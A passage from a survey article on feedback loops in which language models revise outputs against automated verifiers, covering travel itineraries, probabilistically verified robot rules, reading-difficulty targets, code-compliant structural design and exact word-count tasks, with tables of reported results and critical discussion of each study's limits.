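Travel planning is closer to that kind of problem. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on the 180 requests mentioned in the first section, taken from a public benchmark. One request asks for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with a budget of $1,400. The prompt includes data on flights, restaurants, sights and places to stay, and the model has to choose among them.

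Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes an itinerary.
2. A format critic checks that it is valid JSON with every required field. If not, the model has to fix the format first.
3. Other critics check common-sense requirements, such as not repeating a restaurant, and hard constraints, such as the budget and the type of room.
4. If any critic objects, the controller adds the objections to the original prompt and the model tries again, for up to ten rounds.

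One set of objections to the Myrtle Beach trip was that the chosen room required a longer stay and that the day 3 breakfast was not in the data.

| Model and method | Itineraries that passed every check |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, single prompt | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAct (alternates reasoning and actions) | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Reflexion | 0% |
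| GPT-3.5 Turbo, loop with format critic only | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, loop with hard-constraint critics only | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, loop with common-sense critics only | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, loop with all critics | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, single prompt | 4.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, loop with all critics | 20.6% |

The rates are low because an itinerary must pass every check. With a single prompt, GPT-4 Turbo satisfied 84.9 percent of the individual common-sense requirements, but only 25.6 percent of its itineraries satisfied all of them, and 4.4 percent also met every hard constraint.

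These results depend on an unusually favorable verifier. The critics reused the benchmark's grading code, so they tested exactly what the final score measured. A travel agency would have to write its own critics, and its customers might care about things that those critics don't cover. However, GPT-4 Turbo could write code for many of the critics that needed only small corrections.

The study also leaves open how much the feedback contributed, because it did not compare the loop with ten independent attempts checked by the same critics.

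A follow-up study extended the loop to trip planning, meeting planning and calendar scheduling, again without that comparison. The gains varied widely. On trips through several European cities, GPT-4o's score rose from 3.4 to 40.0 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 39.4 to 47.0 percent. The models always ran at temperature zero, where resampling would have added little.

The follow-up does contain some evidence about feedback. In calendar scheduling, Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the controller reported only that a time did not work than when it passed on the critics' objections. Passing on just the first objection worked about as well as passing on all of them. They found the same pattern in Blocksworld.

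Asking GPT-4o-mini for several schedules at a time and pursuing each one separately also raised success after ten rounds, from 61.6 to 87.4 percent. This version produced many more schedules, so the gain does not show that this approach works better for the same number of schedules.

In another change, the controller acted on the critics' findings itself instead of relying on the model to follow advice. For example, if a room required a seven-night stay and the trip lasted five, the controller deleted that room from the data in later prompts, so the model could no longer choose it. This raised GPT-4o's success on the travel requests from 21.1 to 36.1 percent. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was negligible (12.2 and 12.7 percent).

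### Plans that have to work on new maps

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) makes the comparison that the travel experiments lack, and feedback did better. The paper studies software that has to adjust when its surroundings change, such as the controller of a robot that moves between buildings with different layouts. In the main test, a simulated robot on a grid must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15.

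The language model writes an ordered list of rules for choosing moves on any map, rather than planning a route. For example, a rule might allow every move that brings the robot closer to the next goal, does not hit a wall and cannot slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models of random processes, then finds the rules' worst-case performance on a given map. The robot must have a probability of at least 0.8 of reaching each goal and at least 0.7 of avoiding the obstacle on the way to each one.

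If the rules fall short, the model gets a report. In one example, the probability of avoiding the obstacle before the first goal was 0.187. The report listed a position from which 19.3 percent of runs failed, the rule responsible, and the risk of collision for each possible move. It left out the best move, because the model might then write a rule for that one position. In its next answer, the model revised the faulty rule by adding a condition that excluded risky moves everywhere.

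To measure the value of these reports, Arya and colleagues replaced them with independent restarts from the original prompt, under the same limits on attempts. On random grids, the loop with feedback averaged 55.8 model calls and the version with restarts averaged 56.0. In both versions, a program then improved the best rule lists through small edits. The score is verified coverage, the share of new maps or games on which PRISM confirms that the rules meet every requirement. The table gives the averages for Claude Haiku 5.5. The single attempts did not get the final edits.

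| Task | Single attempt | Restarts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grids | 76.2% | 77.0% | 91.3% |
| Grids with a common layout | 43.1% | 75.0% | 89.4% |
| Pac-Man, shorter games | 38.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Pac-Man, longer games | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model of a Mars rover | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On random grids, the 14.3-point advantage was statistically significant. The gap was almost the same on grids with a common layout, but the results there varied much more, and the paper doesn't claim significance for them. The researchers also used the shorter Pac-Man games while developing their prompts, so the figures for those games may be somewhat optimistic.

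Arya and colleagues contrast their result with the findings of Stechly and colleagues and of Olausson and colleagues on deterministic tasks, which involve no chance events. They point out that their verifier works on models of random processes and returns quantities. Randomness cannot be the whole explanation, because feedback also helped in Blocksworld, which is deterministic. The content of the verifier's report is a better candidate. Like VAL's messages in Blocksworld, it locates and explains the fault. It also shows how far the rules fall short, so the model can tell whether a revision improved them even when they still fail.

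The outputs also differ. A graph coloring solves one graph, and a new attempt may succeed by chance. A rule list has to work on maps the model has never seen. Adding one condition can fix the same fault on all of them, whereas restarting discards everything that was right in the previous list.

The scoring may also put restarts at a disadvantage. Stechly and colleagues' verifier checked the same answer that was scored, so one lucky attempt was enough. Arya and colleagues chose the rule list that did best on three small training maps, then scored it on new maps. On random grids, restarts raised coverage of the training maps from 50 percent with a single attempt to 75 percent, but raised coverage of the new maps by less than one percentage point. Picking the best of many independent lists may have favored lists that happened to suit the training maps.

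The model may be another reason, since Claude Haiku 5.5 is far newer than the GPT-4 used in the puzzle experiments and may be better at using a report. Arya and colleagues did not run it on the older puzzles, so they cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model. The budgets were also not quite equal, because the feedback prompts were longer.

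## Reading difficulty and building design: numerical targets met by a loop

A numerical target gives a loop more information than a pass-or-fail test. If a text should measure between 10 and 12 on a difficulty scale but measures 16.5, software can compute the direction and size of the error. It can also keep an edit that brings the text closer to the target, even if the text still fails. Two systems from 2026 work this way, one for writing reading passages and one for designing building structures. In both, a language model drafts and revises, while ordinary code measures the result and accepts or rejects it.

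### Turning reading difficulty into a number

Zhou and colleagues tested their system on English reading passages, which had to match a chosen level of difficulty and keep the content of the source. The system measures difficulty with four readability formulas: Flesch-Kincaid Grade, the Automated Readability Index, Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog. Each estimates the US school grade a reader needs, using features that software can count, such as the length of words and sentences. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, for example, is

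0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word gets a grade of 11.1. Splitting the sentences until they average 12 words lowers the grade to 8.0, even if the vocabulary stays the same.

The system uses the mean, g, of the four grades. The formulas often disagree, so a text can rarely score within a narrow band on all four, and a mean gives the loop a single number to adjust. Each level of difficulty corresponds to a band with centre c and half-width h.

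| Level | Band (US grades) | Centre c | Half-width h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 to 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 to 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 to 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 to 20 | 17 | 3 |

The distance from the target is D = |g − c| / h. A text is in the band when D is at most 1.

### One passage through the loop

Suppose a passage about ancient trade routes has a grade of 16.5 and the target is level 3. D is then |16.5 − 11| / 1 = 5.5. The code chooses whether to replace words, restructure sentences or do both, depending on whether the vocabulary, the sentences or both are off target. The model then edits the existing passage rather than writing a new one.

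The first edit lowers the grade to 12.4, so D falls to 1.4. The passage is still too hard, but the code keeps the edit because D fell. The second edit lowers the grade to 11.6 and D to 0.6, and the code accepts the passage. If the second edit had raised the grade to 12.9, the code would have discarded it and tried another kind of edit. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

A long name or number can raise the grade, so an easy way to lower it is to delete facts. To prevent this, the code also gives each edit a content score:

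0.45 × (share of names kept) + 0.35 × (share of numbers kept) + 0.20 × (share of keywords kept).

It discards any edit that scores below 0.72, or below 0.85 for some small edits. An edit that kept every name and keyword but deleted all the numbers would score 0.65 and fail.

According to the paper's abstract, this check rejects any edit that drops names, numbers or keywords, but the formula is more lenient. A passage that keeps all its names and keywords can lose four of its five numbers and still score exactly 0.72. Accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93, and a passage that lost one number in five and nothing else would score 0.93.

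### Results for reading passages

Zhou and colleagues first tested single prompts in 114 jobs with three models. Each prompt gave a topic, a level and a length of 300 or 600 words. They then ran the loop 240 times on passages from the system's archive.

| Model | Single prompt: in band | Loop: in band | Average rounds | Tokens per accepted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 | 19,605 |
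| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 | 15,949 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | not tested | | |
| deepseek-v3.2 | not tested | 95.0% | 1.68 | 8,754 |

The loop is expensive for its output, since a 600-word passage is only about 800 tokens long.

Single prompts produced passages that were, on average, 1.7 to 3.2 grades too easy for levels 1 and 2, 5.5 to 6.7 grades too hard for level 3, and 8.6 to 11.6 grades too hard for levels 4 and 5. After the loop, the average error at levels 2 to 4 was at most 0.23 grades in either direction. Level 1 passages were 0.66 to 1.02 grades above the centre of their band, which put them close to its edge or just past it. Level 5 passages were 1.61 to 2.12 grades above the centre but still inside their band, which is wider.

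Zhou and colleagues suggest that the formulas react strongly to dense vocabulary at the top of the scale, and that small replacements limit how much the loop can adjust there. The stopping rule may also contribute. The loop stops as soon as a passage enters the band, so a passage that starts too hard will tend to finish in the upper part.

### What the comparison leaves open

The loop was not the only difference between the two halves of the experiment, because the single prompts required a new passage while the loop adapted an existing one. The paper does not report how many of the existing passages were in the target band before the first edit, and it includes no significance test. But two models were tested in both halves, and each scored more than 60 points higher with the loop, so the loop very probably helped.

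It is less clear that the loop was necessary. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the task needs feedback rather than a better prompt, but they did not try a prompt that corrects for the pattern in the errors. Their system already does this for length. The models tended to write too little at the easier levels, so a request for 300 words at level 1 becomes a request for 420. (Lengths from 90 to 120 percent of the target are acceptable here. Exact word counts are the subject of the next section.)

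For difficulty, the average grade jumped from about 6 or 7 at level 2 to about 17 at level 3. Such a large jump suggests that the models misunderstood the levels, and a clearer description might have removed much of the error. Bialik and Cummings, in a paper from the education company QuestionWell, found smaller errors in tools that teachers use. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and a product called MagicSchool missed the requested grade by 1.8 to 2.6 grades on average. Their remedy works during generation, like constrained decoding. It tracks the Flesch-Kincaid grade of the unfinished text and adjusts token probabilities to move the grade toward the target.

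For the single prompts, the system regenerated passages of the wrong length, averaging about two attempts per passage, but it did not regenerate passages of the wrong difficulty. A few more attempts might have been enough for passages that came close to the target difficulty. But passages for level 4 missed a band two grades wide by more than eight grades on average, so resampling would probably have failed on most of them.

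### Scoring a loop on the number it optimizes

The loop edits a passage until g is in the band, and the study then counts the passages whose g is in the band. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate is therefore close to a tautology as evidence of how hard the texts are to read. It does show that a loop can move a chosen number into a chosen range, though not always. The study did not test whether people find the passages easier or harder to read.

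There is reason to doubt that the formulas answer that question. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news paragraphs. Each paragraph had an original version and a simpler one written by experienced language teachers. The researchers tested how well 20 scoring methods, including all four of Zhou and colleagues' formulas, predicted how much easier the simpler version was to read. All 20 did poorly. Simple properties of the words, including their length, how common they are and how predictable they are in context, did better. However, the study measured ease of reading, while many of the older formulas were designed to predict comprehension. It also tested the formulas one at a time rather than testing their mean.

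A loop can also push a readability score well past what a human writer would aim for. Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, used a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite Spanish texts in plain language. In each of five cycles, the model revised the text, and the software kept the revision if it raised the average of a readability index and a measure of similarity in meaning to the original. On the development texts, the best version of the loop raised the index (higher means easier) from 65.4 to 72.3, while human adaptations of the same texts scored 60.9. The loop also slightly reduced the overlap in wording with the human adaptations.

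In the official competition, the system had the highest readability index in both of its tasks, but its word overlap was the lowest in one and tied for lowest in the other. There are many good ways to simplify a text, so low overlap does not make the result bad. But Calleja and colleagues had no human judgments of whether the extra points on the index helped readers. Zhou and colleagues' bands avoid this particular problem because D rises again when a text becomes too easy.

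A 2025 competition shows that a perfect score can mean little when teams can test their outputs with the grader. Teams had to simplify English paragraphs to one of two levels on the six-level European scale for language learners. The organizers graded difficulty with a classifier that they had also released to the teams (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification*). The winners generated many candidates with several models, used the official scoring script to keep those closest to the target level, and then chose the one most similar in meaning to the original (Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2025, *EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*).

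Their error was 0.000 levels. Simplifications by the organizers' own English teachers had an error of about 0.6 levels on the same classifier. Unless the winning system was better than the teachers at writing to a given level, its perfect score mainly shows that it matched the classifier. Alva-Manchego and colleagues concluded that the automatic measures were beginning to lose their ability to distinguish between systems. They had no time or money for an expert review of the outputs.

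Using the scoring method in the loop does not guarantee a good score. In *Know-AI at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran a loop of up to five rounds with GPT-4o. The error was 0.66 levels when a Flesch readability formula guided the loop and 0.70 when one of the organizers' own classifiers did. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, since it accepted any text at or below the target level, including texts that were too easy. Another team submitted two versions of a system that selected among candidates from four models, with errors of 0.16 and 0.19, and a feedback loop with an error of 0.25, although the budgets may have differed.

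An independent test of such a system needs human readers. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Google with 4,563 participants and 31 difficult texts. A loop had improved the simplification prompt over 824 rounds, using language models to grade the results. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the original texts, the simplified ones or both, and asked them multiple-choice questions. Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2 percent for readers of the simplified texts. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and much smaller for most other subjects. These gains are much smaller than a rise from 30 to 95 percent, but they measure comprehension, which matters to readers.

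Guidroz and colleagues also used a stricter content check. A language model splits the original into separate claims, looks for each one in the new text, and penalizes claims that are missing, invented or distorted. Zhou and colleagues' check only detects missing content. They point out that it would pass a text that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", because the number is still there. A model that compares claims could catch the reversal, but it can also make mistakes, which the section on verifiers that make mistakes discusses.

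### From a structural violation to a repair instruction

Some numerical targets are much closer to what people care about. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a loop to beams, trusses and frames. A user describes the structure in ordinary language, and the model chooses its material and dimensions. A finite-element program then divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how far it bends and how much stress it carries. Another program compares the results with the limits on bending, stress and slenderness in Chinese standards for concrete and steel.

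A 12-metre beam supported at each end may sag by at most its span divided by 250, or 48 mm. If the model's first design sags by 58 mm, which is 21 percent too much, the software lists the type of violation, the measured value, the limit and the excess, and adds a direction for the repair. In an example from the paper, the prompt lists deflection as 21 percent over the limit, with instructions to make the section taller or use a higher grade of material, and not to shrink the section. The model then proposes new dimensions and both programs run again, for up to ten rounds.

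The size of the excess indicates how large the change should be. The sag of a rectangular beam is inversely proportional to the cube of its height, so making this one 7 percent taller would reduce the sag to about 47 mm, ignoring the added weight. The advice about material is less reliable. A higher grade of steel is stronger but hardly any stiffer, so it would leave the sag almost unchanged. Such bad advice wastes a round, but it cannot get a faulty beam accepted, because the programs measure every new design.

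Once a design meets the limits, the system scores it from 0 to 100 on safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the model proposes three variants, and the software analyzes them and keeps the best. Rules restrict the trade-offs. For example, the model may not reduce the section when the safety score is below 75.

Luo and colleagues also tested the analysis program, because an error there would affect every verdict. On ten standard problems, its results were within 1 percent of textbook solutions or within 2 to 3 percent of another engineering program's results. The system also shows the user a drawing before the analysis so that they can correct misunderstandings, such as taking the total length for the span. Checking against the limits would not reveal this mistake, since a beam with the wrong span can meet all of them. The automated experiments used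 scripted answers in place of a user.

### Results for structural design

Luo and colleagues ran each of the 44 test cases ten times with DeepSeek V4 at temperature zero, so the first designs were essentially identical across runs.

| Structure | Cases | Compliant without feedback | Compliant with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam supported at both ends | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Beam fixed at one end | 8 | 100% | 100% |
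| Beam over several spans | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame of beams and columns | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

All the improvement came from the 19 cases where the first design broke a limit. Without the feedback loop, giving the model analysis tools or dividing the work among five specialized agents produced the same compliance rate as a single prompt, 56.8 percent.

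Some of the first designs were too weak, and others were needlessly heavy. The loop reduced average material use by 5.8 percent, and the designs' lowest safety factors fell on average from about 10.4 to 6.7. The system's own safety score still rose from 76.7 to 83.8, probably because more designs met the limits. The quality score is circular in the same way as Zhou and colleagues' success rate, because the system uses it to choose among variants. Luo and colleagues therefore also report material and safety factors.

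They also removed parts of the system one at a time, on nine of the cases.

| Part removed | Compliant designs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72.4 |
| Repair after violations | 71.1% | 68.4 |
| Choice among variants | 100% | 67.5 |
| Citations of the building standards | 100% | 72.3 |
| Rules on trade-offs | 100% | 72.0 |

The repair step clearly matters for compliance. The citations may help an engineer audit the design, but they did not improve it. Luo and colleagues credit the repair message's detail about the size and direction of each violation, but the experiment does not show how much that detail contributed, because they never tested a message that contained only the word "rejected". They also did not compare repair with fresh attempts.

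They also argue that compliance comes from the verifier rather than the model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100 percent too. That test covered only five cases and two capable models. A weak model might do much worse even with correct feedback, as one did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

The complete system needed two to three times as much computation as the version without feedback. In 25 trials through its web interface, a design took about two minutes and 181,000 tokens on average.

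### Faults that the permitted edits cannot reach

All the failures, about six, were among the 90 frame runs. Luo and colleagues attribute them to the layout. The loop can resize a beam or column but cannot add or move a column, so it cannot fix a frame with a bad layout.

Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The loop ran ten times on each frame and failed only six times in total, so acceptable dimensions existed for all nine layouts, and the loop sometimes missed them. The layout may have made them hard to find. The explanation fits the quality scores better than it fits the failures. Frames averaged only 64.8 after the loop, compared with 77.7 for trusses, and changing the size of the parts does little to spread the forces more evenly.

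Zhou and colleagues' loop is similarly restricted. It can replace words and restructure sentences but cannot reorganize a passage or choose different content. A text about marine ecosystems may need certain long words, and the content check discourages the model from removing them. This could be one reason level 1 passages stayed near the top of their band.

A loop can correct a fault only if it measures the fault and permits an edit that would fix it. When the permitted edits are too narrow, more rounds will not help, and the designer has to allow larger changes, as Luo and colleagues plan to do by letting their loop change the layout. Zhou and colleagues, however, limited their edits because rewriting a whole passage would discard the progress from earlier rounds, and it would also create new chances to lose or alter facts.

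When the measurement is too narrow, the loop needs another verifier. This problem is harder to notice than a missed target because the output passes. Luo and colleagues' system reported the frames it could not fix as failures and listed the remaining violations. A passage with a reversed statistic would still count among Zhou and colleagues' successes if it met the target reading difficulty.

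## Exact word counts: how models respond to complete and correct feedback

A repair loop can fail because the feedback is wrong or incomplete. When GPT-4 criticized its own graph colorings, for example, it missed real conflicts and invented others. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using only requirements that code can check completely. After each draft, the code listed every remaining violation, and the same code decided whether the draft had succeeded. Any failure therefore had to come from how the model used correct feedback.

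The tasks formed three families of 480 cases each. In the exact-length family, a text had to contain a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and keep three to five given words or phrases. The report gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The lexical family required particular words, sometimes at a given position in the text or at the end of a given sentence. The compositional family fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. Every lexical and compositional case had a human-written text that met all its requirements, so each was solvable.

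Each of the 19 models wrote a first draft and could revise it up to eight times. The prompt included all the earlier drafts and reports. Unlike the reading-difficulty loop, this one always continued from the latest draft, even if it was worse than the one before.

### Success after eight revisions

The table shows nine of the models, with the percentage of cases in which a draft met every requirement.

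| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
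| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models nearly solved these tasks, so the paper's title, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, fits the weaker models much better.

Below the top models, larger models did not reliably score higher. Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher mean score than Llama 3.1 70B. The ranking also changed with the task. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22 points lower on lexical tasks. Some of the weak results may have occurred because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, wherever the software allowed it, in the models they ran on their own machines.

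The loop helped most with exact length. GPT-5.6 Sol got the word count and the phrases right in 5.2 percent of first drafts. It had solved 32.4 percent of the cases after one revision, 63.0 percent after two and 96.0 percent after four.

The study did not compare revision with fresh attempts, but the first drafts allow a rough estimate. If every new draft had a 5.2 percent chance of success, nine independent drafts would solve 1 − 0.948⁹, or 38 percent, of the cases. They would solve fewer if some cases were harder than others. The loop, which also produced at most nine drafts, solved 99.6 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 27 percent for fresh drafts, compared with 79.4 percent for the loop. Repair has a large advantage here because the report supplies an accurate word count, which the model is bad at producing itself. Qwen3 1.7B did not benefit. Its loop solved 1.5 percent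 of the cases, compared with an estimated 2 percent for fresh drafts.

The benefit of extra revisions also varied. Between the fourth and eighth revisions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points on exact length, while most models had almost stopped improving on lexical tasks by then. Jiang and colleagues also extended 144 failed runs from six of the smaller models to 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

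The verifier checks only the word count and the required phrases, so a bad text can still pass. When the researchers also required that a classifier's score for contradictions between neighboring sentences not rise, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 88 to 42 percent. This drop is weak evidence that the texts got worse, because a score that fluctuated at random would rise about half the time.

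### Different models revising the same draft

A model that starts with a better draft has less to fix. To remove this advantage, Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise identical first drafts in 240 of the exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B was one member of every pair.

| Other model | Llama's drafts: Llama / other model | Other model's drafts: Llama / other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% / 17.1% | 84.6% / 15.8% |
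| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% / 33.8% | 81.2% / 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% / 12.9% | 85.4% / 8.3% |

Llama led by at least 42 points in every comparison, so the gap must arise during revision. The paper also notes that Llama did better with the other models' drafts than with its own, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The format of the conversation also affects success. Instruction-tuned models are trained with special markers around each message, and each model in this comparison received its own markers. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the exact-length tasks as plain text instead, its success rate fell from 79.0 to 47.7 percent. A model's apparent skill at revision therefore depends partly on the software that formats its messages.

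### Requested and actual changes in length

Word counts make it easy to compare what a report asks for with what the model does. Suppose a draft has 120 words and the target is 100. The requested change is −20, and the model might respond in any of these ways:

| Response | New length | Actual change | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | 100 | −20 | None |
| Undershoot | 108 | −12 | 8 words too many |
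| Overshoot | 94 | −26 | 6 words too few |
| Large overshoot | 75 | −45 | 25 words too few |
| No response | 120 | 0 | 20 words too many |
| Wrong direction | 125 | +5 | 25 words too many |

If the model undershoots or modestly overshoots, the text still ends up closer to the target, and the next correction it has to make is smaller. A large overshoot leaves the text further from the target than before, even though the model moved in the right direction.

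In a normal run, each model works on its own drafts, which makes the models' responses to feedback hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave ten models the same texts and changed only the target, asking for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. For each model, they plotted the median actual change against the requested change to get a response curve. A model that always made exact corrections would produce a straight diagonal line. They drew the curves from 24 texts and checked them on 48 others, where each model's curve had much the same shape.

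The next table gives the results for the 48 texts. Its first two columns overlap because a large overshoot counts in both. A base model is trained only to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests.

| Model | Right direction | Error grew | Length unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
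| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Tuned Qwen made the error worse less often than tuned Llama did, yet it solved only 9.6 percent of the exact-length cases in the main experiment, compared with Llama's 79.4 percent. Half of Qwen's edits left the length unchanged (last column), which may explain the gap. After an edit that makes the error worse, the loop measures the new length and gives the model a new correction, but after an edit that leaves the length unchanged, it repeats the same one.

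Small requests are especially important because any run that approaches its target ends with them. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every request from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. Drafts this close to the target will therefore often stay the same length, and the model solved 15.4 percent of the cases. Larger Qwen3 models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version could delete too much when asked to shorten a text but added too little when asked to lengthen one.

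Gemma 2 9B solved only 29.6 percent of the exact-length cases, even though its medians stayed fairly close to the diagonal in both directions. Individual edits can miss an exact target even when their median is right.

The curves also predict real runs less well than the paper suggests. Jiang and colleagues used each model's curve to predict its edits in the main experiment, with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.4 for a single curve shared by all the models. But only some of the models accounted for the improvement, and for Llama the shared curve was better. For six of the nine models, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The curves are most useful as a description of how models respond to a single request.

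A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations, taken just before the model began to write, easily detected whether the text was too long or too short. It was right 90 percent of the time for the base Llama, although that model edited in the right direction only 31 percent of the time. The prompt states the direction, so the activations should contain it. The result makes it unlikely that the base model failed because it didn't encode the direction, but it can't show whether the model used that information when writing.

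### Drafts that come back

In many failed runs, the model stopped producing new text. Jiang and colleagues found that a rejected draft matched an earlier one character for character in 84.8 percent of failed runs on exact length, 78.7 percent on lexical tasks and 90.2 percent on compositional tasks.

The most common failure was a run that ended with the same draft three times in a row. This accounted for 55.4, 48.9 and 71.2 percent of failures in the three families. In a smaller group of failures, the model alternated between a few drafts. It might cut a 103-word text to 97 words, get a request for three more, restore the original 103 words and repeat this until the budget ran out.

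Runs with more repetition were less likely to succeed later. The researchers analyzed 6,274 exact-length runs that had not succeeded by the fourth revision, adjusting for the size of the remaining error, the missing phrases, the model and other differences. The estimated odds of success in the last four revisions were about 5 percent as high for a run made up entirely of repeats as for one with none (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 13 percent). The section on mathematical models of the loop discusses what this repetition means for theorems that predict convergence.

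The sampling settings probably made exact repeats more common. The models run on the researchers' own machines always picked the most likely token, and they produced 4,622 of the 5,272 exact-length failures. Random sampling would prevent some of the repeats, but it might not lead to more successes. In a test on 60 cases, three of these models succeeded about as often with random sampling as without it.

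Less repetition does not necessarily mean more success. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the weights in the last 11 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layters with those of its base model. The share of runs with a repeated draft fell by 38.5 percentage points, but the success rate also fell, from 32.5 to 9.6 percent. Replacing so many weights damages other abilities too, so the experiment cannot settle whether repetition causes failure, but it does show that a model can produce a new draft every time and still fail.

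### Deleting the earlier dialogue

One possible cause of repetition is the conversation itself. By the fifth revision, the prompt may contain several copies of the same rejected text, and language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. Jiang and colleagues tested this by taking runs that had begun to repeat and continuing each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report. Everything else was the same, including the number of revisions left.

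| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs): full / deleted | GLM-4 9B (120 runs): full / deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual success | 10.8% / 21.7% | 3.3% / 8.3% |
| Gain in escape from repetition | 42.2 points | 49.2 points |
| Gain in edits in the right direction | 32.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Gain in edits that reduced the error | 18.1 points | 24.2 points |

Here, escape means that the next draft differed from every earlier one. The deletion clearly changed how the models edited. Eventual success rose from 9 to 18 runs for Llama (10.8 points) and from 4 to 10 for GLM (5.0 points), but the initial rates were very low, and most runs still failed after the deletion. Llama's gain was borderline significant (p = 0.064, exact test).

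A small follow-up with GLM used 60 runs from the other two families and varied how much of the conversation remained. The escape rate was 10 percent with the full history, 25 percent with the last two drafts and reports, 52 percent with only the last draft and report, and 67 percent with no history. The eventual success rate never exceeded 5 percent.

With other models, the effect sometimes reversed. Across 868 runs of Gemma, Qwen and Falcon on lexical and compositional tasks, deleting the history changed the escape rate by −61 to +36 points, depending on the model and task. Eventual success changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points, except in one model-task combination with only 11 runs.

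Part of the reversal occurred because some models repeated their draft at the first revision. Deleting the history at that point recreates the prompt that had just produced the repeat, and in 199 of 209 such cases the model wrote the same text again. Excluding these cases changed Qwen's result on sentence lengths from a 32-point loss in escape to a 13-point gain. A revision loop should therefore clear its history only when there are earlier revisions to delete, or change something else in the prompt.

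Software can detect a repeat with very little computation by comparing each new draft with the old ones. The experiment with shared drafts suggests that passing the draft to another model would work better than clearing the history. Llama eventually succeeded from 85.4 percent of GLM's first drafts, while GLM itself succeeded from 8.3 percent. However, those were fresh drafts, and nobody has tested whether the advantage is as large once a run has begun to repeat.

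### Hints from a model that knows the answer

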